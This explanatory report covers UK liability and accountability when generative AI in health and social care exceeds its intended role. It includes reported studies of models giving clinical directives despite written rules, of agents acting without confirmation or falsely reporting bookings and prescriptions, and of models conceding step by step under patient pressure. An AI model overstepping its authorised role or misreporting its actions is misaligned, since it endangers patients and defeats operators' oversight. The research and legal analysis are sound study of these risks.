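# Liability and accountability when generative AI exceeds its intended role in health and social care

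## The systems, the parties and the legal terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. Hospitals, GP surgeries, care homes and council social work teams use it mostly for paperwork. In British general practice the most common product is the AI scribe, a tool that records a conversation and drafts notes or letters from it (NHS England calls this "ambient voice technology"). Companies supply these systems for particular jobs, but sometimes a system goes beyond its job, as when a scribe proposes a treatment or a booking assistant gives clinical advice. If a patient then comes to harm, the questions are who has to explain what happened and who has to pay.

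In an invented example, a 76-year-old woman sees a salaried GP about a painful knee. She has an irregular heartbeat and takes the full dose of apixaban to prevent blood clots. She mentions in passing that she bruises easily. An AI scribe records the appointment and drafts a note. The note describes the knee and the bruising correctly, but under "Plan" it halves the apixaban dose, which nobody had discussed. The GP, eleven hours into the working day with four patients still waiting, skims the note and signs it. A colleague changes the repeat prescription to match. Seven weeks later the patient has a stroke.

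The scribe's error is realistic. Before approving 20 scribes for doctors, the purchasing agency of Ontario, Canada, had each supplier run its product on two simulated consultations. Nine of the 20 fabricated material, including suggestions for blood tests or therapy that nobody in the recordings had made, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The patient watchdog Healthwatch England has collected similar cases from real records. One scribe recorded a drug with a similar name to the one prescribed, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

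### Why the output varies, and how widely staff use it

A typical scribe uses speech recognition to turn the recording into a transcript. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, then writes the note from the transcript, one word or part of a word at a time. Each time, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, given the transcript and the note so far, and picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same recording can produce different notes. This procedure does not restrict the note to what people said. Medical texts often mention a change of dose soon after bruising in a patient on a blood thinner, so the model can assign a high probability to a change of dose even when nobody proposed it.

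Older decision-support software was easier to confine to its intended role because it typically gave a single result, such as a 78% risk of sepsis, and left the doctor to work out what that meant for the patient. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, point out that a generative system produces a full account in fluent prose, including the diagnosis and plan. They suggest, as a hypothesis to be tested, that doctors check such prose less critically than they would a number.

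Survey estimates of how many UK GPs use AI scribes differ widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that about 14% of 1,003 GPs used them in August 2025. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 40% of 598 GPs, with users relying on the tools in 60% of their consultations on average. Growth may explain part of the gap. The GPs in the later survey were also younger and more often male than the profession, but weighting the answers to correct for this raised the figure slightly, to 43%, so a more likely cause is that GPs who used scribes were more inclined to respond. Most current users wanted help with notes. Nine per cent described using the scribe for clinical decisions such as refining a diagnosis, which Derksen and colleagues class as beyond its intended use.

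Many GPs also use general chatbots. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that a quarter used generative AI of some kind in clinical work in 2025, that 27% of those users sought possible diagnoses from it, and that 95% reported no professional training. Official policy favours scribes. In January 2026 NHS England published a list of 19 suppliers that had certified their own compliance with its standards, and it estimated a saving of two to three minutes per patient, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. These figures all come from health care; councils and care homes use similar note-taking tools, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count for them.

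### The parties and what each controls

The scribe in the incident is the work of two companies, though in other cases one company may fill both roles. The model developer built the underlying language model. It controls the training, the model's general tendency to invent material and the timing of updates, and it probably knows nothing of this surgery. The application developer turned the model into a scribe. It wrote the standing instructions for what a note should contain, chose to include a "Plan" heading, and could have made the screen flag any line with no match in the transcript. It also wrote the labelling and marketing that define the product's intended purpose, which is the use for which the maker says it supplies the product. "Vendor" means either company.

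The surgery is the operator, the organisation that puts the system to use. Its partners decide which scribe to buy, what staff may do with it (its authorised role), how much training staff get and how many patients a doctor sees in a day. According to Essex LMC's *GPCE Guidance on the use of AI enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), a summary by a local committee that represents GPs, the supplier completes a clinical safety file under one NHS standard, DCB0129, and the practice completes its own under another, DCB0160, together with a data protection assessment. In practice, the partners' control can be limited. When Derksen and colleagues asked current users why they had chosen their scribe, 63% cited a colleague's recommendation and only 26% said that the practice had commissioned it.

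The GP controls the last step. She can read the draft, correct it or refuse to sign it, but she cannot see why the line about apixaban appeared. Guidance summarised by Essex LMC requires her to validate the whole draft because the finished note counts as hers. The patient has the least control. She could have declined the recording, or read the note afterwards and queried it. Healthwatch England found that it is often patients who spot such errors. By then, a doctor has usually signed the note.

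### Five kinds of responsibility

People who ask "who is responsible?" after an incident like this may be asking several questions at once. In April 2026 the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of the health and care professions, asked who will be "held ethically and legally responsible" when a bad AI recommendation leads to harm. The ethical and legal answers can differ. Xu and colleagues separate five layers, and the table applies a version of their scheme to the incident.

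| Kind | What it involves | In the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame | The GP skimmed the note, but a manager who overfilled her day, or an engineer who knew of the fault and kept quiet, may deserve more of the blame. |
| Professional accountability | Explaining one's conduct to a professional regulator | The GP may have to justify her signature to the General Medical Council (GMC). |
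| Organisational responsibility | Choosing, setting up and supervising the system properly | The partners have to show why they picked this scribe and how they trained staff to check it. |
| Regulatory duty | Obeying the rules for care providers and for products | The surgery answers to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), and the application developer answers to the device regulator if the scribe is a medical device. |
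| Legal liability | Compensating the person harmed | The patient claims damages for the stroke. |

Liability and accountability do not always arise together. If a pharmacist had noticed the halved dose before the patient took any tablets, nobody would owe the patient compensation for an injury, but the GMC could still ask about the signature and the CQC about the training. Conversely, partners who acted sensibly may still have to pay for an employee's mistake.

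The regulators spread accountability more widely than many doctors fear. Under the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors are responsible for the decisions they take with AI, but any developer, employer or doctor who helped create, test or update a tool remains responsible for that work once the tool is in use. The CQC, which inspects health and social care providers in England, does not approve particular technologies, as Mills & Reeve's *Regulator sets out its approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. It applies its existing regulations to how providers use them, and its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* lists "clear mechanisms for addressing issues or harm caused by AI" among the principles providers should follow. The CQC has also warned that "accountability and liability can be unclear" when things go wrong, as quoted in Pulse's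 *Use of AI 'does not predict specific rating' during inspections, says CQC*. That uncertainty already affects behaviour. In the Derksen survey, 28% of the GPs who had given up their scribe cited medicolegal and liability issues.

### Negligence and product liability

Legal liability can arise from a contract or from a duty the law imposes whether or not anyone agreed to it. An NHS patient has no contract with her surgery or with the companies behind its software, so her main claim is in negligence. She must prove four things against each person or organisation she sues.

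1. Duty: the defendant owed her a duty to take care. Between doctor and patient this is long settled. Between a patient and a distant model developer it is open to argument.
2. Breach: the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law expects of a person doing that task. For the GP, the dispute would be over how closely a competent doctor reads a draft note.
3. Causation: the breach caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened anyway, "but for" the breach.
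4. Damage: she suffered harm of a kind for which the law gives compensation. Here it is the stroke and what follows from it.

A claim fails if any one element is missing. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) stresses that a claimant must prove breach and causation separately, with causation proved on the balance of probabilities. Some patients have strokes even on the full dose of apixaban. If the experts put the chance that the full dose would have prevented this stroke at 60%, the patient succeeds on causation, but if they put it at 40%, she fails, however careless the signature was.

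In negligence, the claimant must show that somebody was at fault. Product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't require this, but she would have to prove that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. A negligence claim against the application developer would be about what its engineers tested, what they knew and what warnings they gave, while a claim under the Act would be about whether people are entitled to expect a scribe that never invents a change of dose.

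The Act was written for tangible goods, and Clyde & Co think it probably covers radiology equipment with built-in AI but not a chatbot on a doctor's screen. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, intends to review the point. The European Union has already widened its definition of a product to include software and AI systems, according to the English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*.

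### Why nobody can sue the scribe

English law recognises human beings as natural persons and bodies such as companies and councils as legal persons. An AI system is neither, so it cannot owe a duty, own money or pay damages. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* says responsibility for harm has to fall on a natural or legal person instead.

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a medical secretary had carelessly typed the line about apixaban, the surgery's partners would be liable for the secretary's negligence. But software typed it, and nobody can be vicariously liable for software, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains. This can make it harder to hold anyone liable for the same mistake, because the patient has to show that someone used the scribe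 carelessly, or that the surgery or a vendor was at fault, unless she can rely on product liability or on a duty that the operator cannot delegate.

### The Legal Statement of July 2026

Very few claims about harm from AI have reached the English courts. The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026, gives the fullest account of how judges might approach such a claim, but it has no legal force. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs it. Six barristers wrote the statement: Matthew Lavy KC, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. LawtechUK, the programme the Taskforce belongs to, lists eight experts they consulted, and a public consultation ran for a month early in 2026.

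Vos reduces the Statement to three questions: when developers and others in the supply chain are liable, when users are, and when a professional is liable for failing to use AI. The drafters generally think English law can already deal with these questions without a special liability regime. In a phrase quoted in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), English law is a "well-developed flexible common law system". The drafters treat AI as unusual in three respects. According to SCL, these are that its outputs do not follow predictably from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over the result. All three apply to the apixaban note. The drafters think courts can apply the ordinary rules of negligence despite these features.

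No court has to follow the Statement. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes its disclaimer that it "is not intended to be legal advice", though the firm expects it to shape judicial thinking. English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* The Taskforce's job includes promoting the use of English law, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) records, so it was unlikely to announce that English law had failed.

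The Statement's conclusion that judges have the tools to decide a claim does not mean that an injured patient will win one. It also leaves several points open, including highly autonomous systems and how to prove causation when nobody can see how the AI reached its output. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the expert group, notes that the Statement deals only with unintended harm and leaves out data protection and issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. The Statement does discuss an NHS trust's duty to its patients, but it does not cover part of the legal position of a council that uses AI to help decide who receives care.

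## What it means for a system to exceed its role

The scribe in the apixaban case was neither sold as an adviser on drug doses nor approved by the surgery for that use. The vendor decides what a product is for and the operator decides what its staff may do with it, and these decisions can differ.

### Intended purpose and authorised role

Under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, a product's intended purpose is the use its maker describes on the labelling, in the instructions or in promotional material. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, uses the same documents to decide whether a product is a medical device (MHRA, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026).

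A company's claims about its software, rather than the software's capabilities, can determine its purpose. The MHRA describes two scribes that work identically. One company sells its scribe for writing summaries, while the other claims that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Only the second product has a medical purpose. A general disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not cancel a medical claim made elsewhere, even in a sales presentation. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar tools could face different rules because of how companies market them rather than how they function in practice.

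The authorised role consists of the tasks the operator has approved and any conditions on who may use the system, for which patients and with what checks. If the operator has approved no tasks, the system has no authorised role. No statute defines the role, but a well-run surgery will have written down the tasks and conditions in its safety case, data protection assessment and training materials. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to train staff in the approved use and make sure they review and approve outputs before taking further action.

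A vendor might sell an AI scribe for writing notes and letters from any consultation. A surgery could approve it for notes of adult appointments, while the partners also encourage doctors to ask it for possible diagnoses.

| | The surgery has approved this use | The surgery has not approved it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor sells the scribe for this use | Drafting a note of an adult's appointment | Drafting a note of a child's appointment |
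| The vendor does not sell it for this use | Suggesting diagnoses from the transcript | Deciding which callers need an urgent appointment |

A GP who records a child's appointment has broken a local rule but used the product as its vendor intended. If a GP asks the product for a diagnosis, as the partners wished, the partners are mainly responsible for explaining why they approved a use that the vendor never claimed to support.

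### Four kinds of departure

In the apixaban case, the system produced an unrequested output beyond its function, and no person chose that output at the time. The nearest human decision was the vendor's choice of how freely the model could write under "Plan". The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test how device regulation applies to their AI products. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a maker's intentions do not always determine what a language model produces, especially without guardrails (controls that block or remove unwanted outputs).

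The vendor could have predicted that its product would invent lines like this one, though not this exact line. The MHRA calls hallucination, the invention of material, a well-known behaviour of generative AI, and expects makers to reduce the risk through design before they rely on warnings. The surgery had notice too, because NHS England warns operators that these products may introduce new functions unintentionally. Only the GP could have caught this line before it reached the record. A patient using a health chatbot at home may have no such check, since people at the MHRA workshop doubted that lay users would recognise when a product was operating outside its purpose.

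Sometimes staff take a system outside its role by putting it to an unapproved use. A GP types "list likely causes of the bruising" into the scribe's free-text box, or a social worker records a home visit with an app on a personal phone. The GP may not realise that she has gone beyond the tool's purpose. NHS England notes that users can unintentionally obtain prompts for action this way, or even feedback on their own performance. A vendor that provides a free-text box can foresee such requests, and NHS England expects suppliers to guard against them. The maker of the approved scribe has no control over the app on the phone, so the employer has to deal with that through its policies and supervision.

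Health professionals disagree about whether unapproved uses are always wrong. In the pilot survey reported in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, one respondent compared them to prescribing diabetes drugs for weight loss. Another replied that the designed use is the one most likely to have been evaluated. The drug comparison has limits, because a doctor who prescribes a drug for an unlicensed use usually knows it and can look for evidence about that drug. A GP who asks an AI scribe for a diagnosis may not know that this is outside its intended purpose, and may find no evidence about how well it diagnoses.

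A vendor that adds or advertises a new function takes the system beyond its role before anyone uses that function. Suppose an overnight update puts an "Insights" button beside the scribe's draft note, and the vendor's website now advertises help with diagnosis. The intended purpose now includes suggesting diagnoses, which may also make the scribe a medical device. The surgery has not extended its approval, so the suggestions remain outside the authorised role. The vendor knew about the change, and the surgery could have known if it had a way of finding out. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed jointly with the MHRA, asks boards to review changes in functionality and to secure contracts that let them manage those changes, including when the AI model changes.

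Small additions are easier to miss. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a health coach from the weight-loss company Numan. Workshop participants thought that clinician-reviewed test results, a long-term memory and personalised advice could together turn a wellness product into something more like a medical device, even though each feature was low-risk alone. An update to the underlying model can also change what a scribe writes when nobody meant to add a function. Any advice that results is a volunteered output, which the vendor may be able to catch by testing the new version before release.

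A system that can act may take a step that nobody authorised. *Clinical warrant in medical LLM evaluation* (Sariyar, 2026) constructs two cases in which software correctly recommends temporarily stopping a medicine. In the first, it shows the recommendation to the prescriber, who decides, while in the second it stops the medicine before the prescriber has approved. The patient, evidence and advice are the same, but the second system has exceeded its role because being given a function does not by itself give it permission to act.

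Software can stop a medicine only if someone has given it access to the prescribing system. When it exceeds its role in this way, the cause is usually that someone gave it more access than the operator had approved. Both the vendor and the operator's technical staff could have checked that access, but vague language makes it harder to say who should have. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and others in the United States and found no shared meaning for "agentic", the industry's word for AI that can act. They argue that this lets developers, operators and regulators each place responsibility on someone else.

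### Errors within the role

If the scribe had recorded the patient's apixaban dose as 2.5 mg when she said 5 mg, it would have made an error within its role, because recording medicines is part of its job. One way to tell an error from a departure from the role is to ask whether the output would have been part of the job if it had been correct. The surgery wanted the scribe to record the dose correctly, but a diagnosis that nobody mentioned would be outside a note-taker's role even if it were correct and useful.

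The distinction matters because it affects what a court could expect each party to have done beforehand. The vendor sold the scribe to write notes, the surgery should have assessed the risk of inaccurate ones, and the GP should know to check them. A claim about a wrongly recorded dose concerns how well they did those jobs. But probably nobody tested the scribe as an adviser on doses. The vendor can argue that it never supplied the product for that purpose, and the patient can answer that the vendor should have prevented this use. The distinction also affects regulation. According to the MHRA, misuse and unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new intended purpose, but a function that the maker designs and promotes can. None of this by itself decides the patient's negligence claim.

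The patient's lawyers could reasonably describe the apixaban line either as an error within the scribe's role or as an action beyond it. Under the heading "Plan", the line appears to report a decision that the GP did not in fact make, which is an error in a summary the tool was meant to write. But the colleague who changed the prescription took it as an instruction, and that made it a treatment decision, which the scribe had no authority to make.

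Published figures also depend on whether hallucination counts as exceeding a system's role. TORTUS AI, a British company, tested its scribe in the AI Airlock and counted hallucination as a cause of "scope drift". The introduction to its chapter in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) instead treats hallucination as a performance and safety risk, and links an extended purpose to functions that someone designed. According to the MHRA programme report, about 39% of real notes contained possible out-of-scope content without guardrails, and 20% with them. TORTUS's own figures, which count passages of text rather than whole notes, are 2.9% before its hallucination filter and 1.3% after. The two sets are compatible, because notes of about 17 passages would give roughly the MHRA percentages if the faults were randomly distributed. But these counts include invented facts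 of every kind, so they do not show how often the scribe gives advice.

### Six outputs from one scribe

When the MHRA chose TORTUS for the Airlock, it acknowledged in *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* that there was no established benchmark for when AI documentation becomes decision support. Its July 2026 guidance gives worked examples instead of a threshold. Suppose a vendor sells a scribe for notes and letters, a surgery has approved it for only those tasks, and a GP must review every draft. When the woman with the painful knee returns, whether the scribe exceeds its role depends largely on whether it adds anything nobody said and whether its output has any effect before the GP reviews it.

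A patient talks to her GP about her knee for eight minutes and her bruising for ten seconds, and the AI scribe's note puts the bruising first. Every summary needs some order. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) points out that even to write an ordinary summary, the model has to interpret clinical information in ways that may influence the doctor. The scribe has stayed within its role if it is following the GP's own template, but if the vendor designed it to rank symptoms by clinical importance, the ranking is a judgement about the patient. The MHRA case study report lists prioritisation among the designed features that may extend a product's purpose.

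When an AI scribe writes "Allergies: not recorded", it points to a blank field. The MHRA regards reminders about missing data as administrative when the clinician can accept or reject them. "Ask about black stools" is more than a reminder about missing data, because it rests on a suspicion of internal bleeding. NHS England is stricter than the MHRA's example of reminders might suggest. It wants suppliers to reduce the risk of users instructing a scribe to identify missing parts of a consultation, which it mentions alongside suggesting diagnoses.

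A clinical code is a standard label that lets a computer system search for and count conditions. If the GP says "osteoarthritis" and the AI scribe offers the matching code for review, it has only translated a word. But the scribe has made a diagnosis, in the form of a code, if nobody named a condition and it inferred osteoarthritis from a description of pain on the stairs. The MHRA makes the same distinction.

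Naming a likely condition is also outside the role, even if the phrasing is cautious. People at the MHRA workshop felt that "You have this disease" was medical advice but "You may have this disease" was not. The later MHRA guidance is stricter, and treats a product designed to suggest diagnoses for a clinician's review as having a medical purpose.

Next the GP says "paracetamol, one gram, four times a day", and the scribe fills in a prescription for her to check. The scribe has added nothing to what she said, and the MHRA accepts that arranging information into draft orders for a clinician to confirm can be administrative. But this surgery approved the scribe only for notes and letters, so the draft is outside its authorised role. Nobody there has assessed what happens when a mishearing ends up on a prescription form. If the scribe selects the drug or the dose itself, it is also outside its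 intended purpose.

A system that sends a prescription without the GP's review exceeds its role, even if every word matches what she said, because the surgery's approval depends on that review. Another surgery might buy a product sold for automatic prescribing and approve it for that use. Sending the prescription would then be within the system's role, and a wrong dose would be an error within that role.

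### Whether a general-purpose model has a role to exceed

The idea of exceeding a role assumes that a product has a defined use. Ong and colleagues argue that language models fit badly into rules built around a specific use, because one model can summarise general medical information and also suggest diagnoses. Most such models come with no claim that they are suitable for clinical use, according to *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. When a GP asks a general chatbot what might be causing a patient's bruises, the chatbot is doing what people ordinarily use it for, so it is hard to name a role that it has exceeded.

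An AI scribe built on a general model still has an intended role, because the company that built it chose what to sell it for. The role of a plain chatbot is less clear, so the operator has to define it by approving particular uses. If a hospital lets staff use a chatbot only to simplify patient leaflets, asking it for a diagnosis goes beyond that role, regardless of what the model can do.

An organisation's approval is a useful guide to a system's role only when it is specific. A policy that lets staff use AI "to support care" rules out almost nothing. If a GP practice has never considered chatbots, every clinical use is unauthorised, but that reveals little about the system. It is more useful to ask why a GP relied on the chatbot and whether the practice's partners knew. They may well not have known, because uses outside an approved purpose are hard to track, as Ong and colleagues observe.

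### Workflow drift

A system can also exceed its role without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a surgery approves a tool that summarises each patient's record before the appointment, for reference only. In the first month, the GPs read the summary and then open the full record. By the ninth month, most of them prescribe from the summary alone. The software, its output and its labelling have not changed, but staff now act on text they were meant to check. Xu and colleagues call this workflow drift, in which tools without device certification gradually come to guide action without a deliberate decision to deploy them that way.

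A system can drift beyond its intended role because it performs well. People at the MHRA workshop described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians stop checking notes because the system has proved accurate, making their review a weaker safeguard. Drift can also affect how staff approach patients. *Humanistic Meaning-Making and Behavioral Governance in AI-Mediated Nursing Care* gives the example of nurses who look at a risk score before they look at the patient.

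Of the four departures, this is an unapproved use by staff, but it would be unfair to expect each of them to notice it, since their use of the tool changes little from one day to the next. The operator is better placed to notice, if it checks. Airlock participants suggested tracking how long staff spend reviewing outputs and how much they edit them, according to the MHRA programme report. Xu and colleagues warn against relying on time, because a quick review can be effective and a long one can end in uncritical approval. An audit that compares a sample of decisions with the full records would be slower but more informative. If the audit shows the partners that their doctors prescribe from the summary, and they let the practice continue, they will find it hard to argue that it was never part of the tool's authorised role.

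## How systems come to exceed their role, and what has been observed

Workflow drift begins with staff habits, but other departures from a system's intended role often begin earlier, with how companies build a language model into a care product and later change it.

### Abilities the product does not need

Developers of applications that write clinical notes usually start from a general language model, which the model developer has trained to answer whatever people ask, rather than train one just for notes. They add instructions, and perhaps some extra training on clinical notes, but neither reliably erases what the model has already learned, such as how doctors adjust doses of blood thinners.

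*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that these leftover abilities conflict with European device law, which requires a maker to define its product's risks and then reduce them. It is hard to list the risks of a product that can respond to almost any question. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) notes that a patient-support chatbot may give administrative information in one exchange and influence treatment in the next, depending on what the patient asks. Suppose a patient asks a booking assistant for a Thursday appointment, then asks whether she can skip tonight's tablet. An ordinary booking form has no field for the second question, but a language model will produce some answer unless its makers have found a way to prevent it.

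A vendor that tests only for accuracy will miss out-of-scope advice that happens to be correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore recommends testing for such advice separately.

### What written instructions can do

The usual way to confine a general model is to write standing instructions, which the software places before the user's words each time. Developers train models to give these instructions extra weight, but the instructions work by changing the probabilities of the words that follow, so "Never state a diagnosis" makes a diagnosis less likely but not impossible. If the model does write one, a filter can still remove it.

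Instructions can also conflict. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for monitoring hospital patients at the bedside, tells its model never to state a diagnosis but requires a concrete recommended action in every summary. Such a recommendation can imply a diagnosis, since recommending antibiotics, for example, strongly suggests that the patient has an infection.

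Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a model from giving answers like those of a medical device. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024, and judged the answers against 2022 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under that guidance, software counts as a device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if it supports decisions in an emergency, when a doctor has no time to review the reasoning.

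Each chat opened with the same instructions, which described the model as a decision-support tool in a doctor's office that the FDA had not authorised. The instructions therefore allowed it to offer information and recommendations to a health professional, but prohibited advice that would replace or direct the professional's judgement. They also stated that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break these rules, especially in a severe, time-critical illness.

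The researchers then made three requests in turn. First they asked about preventive care for an invented patient. Next they described an emergency: cardiac arrest in the cardiology scenario, sepsis in family medicine, anaphylaxis in immunology, stroke in neurology and opioid overdose in psychiatry. Finally they posed as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran each scenario five times on each model, then repeated everything with 48 examples from the FDA guidance added to the opening text. Each percentage below is based on 25 answers, five for each scenario.

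| Request | Model | Device-like answers, rules only | Device-like answers, rules and 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Preventive care | Llama-3 | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |
| Emergency | Llama-3 | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | GPT-4 | 80% | 68% |
| Intern's plea | Llama-3 | 36% | 76% |

The examples made no overall difference in the emergencies. After the intern's plea, Llama-3 gave device-like advice in 19 answers with the examples and 9 without them. GPT-4 gave three fewer such answers with the examples, a difference that could easily be chance. The plea followed the emergency in the same chat, so its effect on its own cannot be determined from these figures.

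The zero for Llama-3 on preventive care does not count four of the 25 answers under the rules alone, in which device-like advice appeared on the screen before an apology replaced it. A filter seems to have made the replacement. If so, it removed advice that the instructions had failed to prevent.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, although their own table of selected answers shows Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which it treats. Some of the advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, suited only a trained clinician, but much of it was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an overdose. A model that withheld such advice would have followed its instructions, but a patient might have died as a result.

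The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They tested two models with two ways of writing the instructions, and did not place either model in a real clinic. The FDA guidance is not binding, and neither company sold its model for this task. The researchers also seem to have typed the rules into an ordinary chat, whereas a vendor would normally put them in the standing instructions. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman concluded more broadly that it is very hard to keep these models to one approved use.

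### What has changed with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the models of 2026. The nearest test is *PatientAgentBench* (2026), in which Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon put ten models through the same 1,200 conversations with simulated patients. The standing instructions allowed each model to educate patients and mention likely causes, but prohibited definitive diagnoses and stopping a medicine without a clinician's approval.

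Two AI judges scored every conversation. The four strongest models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, passed on clinical safety in 98% or 99% of conversations, while the weakest, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, passed in 56%. The Qwen model was the most likely to give direct medication orders, such as telling a patient to stop taking methotrexate right away. When the researchers improved the instructions without changing the model, pass rates rose to nearly 99% on all six measures, so the wording of instructions matters more than the Weissman results might suggest.

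These figures do not show how often systems exceed their role, because the safety score also covers things like giving a suicidal patient a crisis line number. Omitting that number accounted for most of the rare outright failures among the strongest models. Both judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also among the models tested, and they ranked first and second. But they scored safety almost a full point lower, on a five-point scale, than the clinicians who checked a sample of 75 conversations. The best models probably keep to written limits better than GPT-4 did in 2024, but at 10,000 conversations a month, a 1% failure rate would produce 100 failures.

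The FDA replaced its guidance on 6 January 2026. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey reports an expert's view that the new guidance reverses the 2022 position on two uses in radiology. Some answers that Weissman and colleagues counted as device-like might not count under the new guidance.

### When text becomes action

A model on its own produces only text. To let it act, a company connects it to other software and gives it a list of commands, such as booking an appointment or requesting a repeat prescription. The model writes a command in a set format, and the software carries it out, possibly before anyone has read it.

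Vatanparvar and colleagues gave their models 15 such commands and told them to confirm important actions first. The weaker models often went ahead without asking, and one simulated patient replied, "Wait, did you actually send that?" Some models also reported bookings and prescription requests that they had never made. Under the test for distinguishing errors from departures, a booking assistant that falsely reports a booking makes an error within its role. Such an error may still harm a patient as much as a departure would, for example if she believes that her tablets are on their way.

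In the same benchmark, the judges marked models down for processing a routine request, such as a repeat prescription, without asking about symptoms or other medicines. But a surgery that had approved an assistant only for administration would regard those clinical questions as outside its role. An operator that wants the safer behaviour has to approve a wider role and accept the checks that go with it.

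Companies can limit what actions a conversation with an AI system can trigger. In September 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription-only tool for people who take insulin. According to IntuitionLabs, one part of the product talks to the patient and records blood glucose, meals and symptoms, while a separate part carries out dosing instructions defined by a physician. With this design, a mistaken statement from the language model should not change the dose, but a wrongly recorded glucose reading still might.

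### Long conversations

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once that conversation includes a small concession by the model, a slightly larger one fits it better than a refusal does.

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, looked for this effect in conversations about mental health. They had 50 simulated patients each talk to three models, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3, for up to 20 turns. When the patients followed a script of slowly rising pressure, the models crossed a preset limit in 87% of conversations, on average at about the ninth turn. When the patients adapted to each reply and pressed further at any sign of weakness, the models crossed the limit in 88% of conversations, but sooner, on average between the fourth and fifth turns.

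About half of the breaches were absolute reassurances, such as promising a patient that nothing would go wrong. In roughly a fifth, the system took on a professional's role. In one conversation, a man who had recently stopped drinking asked for a private sponsor, and Gemini agreed to strict, confidential check-ins every night. Direct medical advice was rare, so a vendor that checks only for diagnoses and drug doses would miss most of these breaches.

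The scripted patients asked for more as each conversation went on, so the study cannot separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the pressure in it. A model might have given way to the ninth message even if that message had come first. One AI model, GPT-5.2, wrote the patients, played them and judged the replies, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. Real patients may press less hard, or in ways the scripts did not include.

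### Changes after approval

An operator approves a system based on how it behaves at the time, but later versions can behave differently. Sonali Sharma of Stanford University tested 15 models released since 2022 on 500 health questions. More than 26% of answers from the 2022 models carried a medical warning, but fewer than 1% from the 2025 models did, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A surgery that allowed a chatbot partly because it told people to see a doctor could have lost that protection without knowing.

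Operators cannot always tell when a model has changed. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, a 2026 dental study, used the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It warns that their vendors do not disclose whether the model behind a given name stays the same. Application developers can often choose a fixed version, but only until the model developer retires it.

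The FDA raised the problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, accepting that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" before a generative device goes on sale, as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The agency suggests more monitoring after launch, which may have to cover the underlying model as well as the maker's own product, according to the law firm Katten. It also asked what should be expected of vendors that do not own the model their product depends on.

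### Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot

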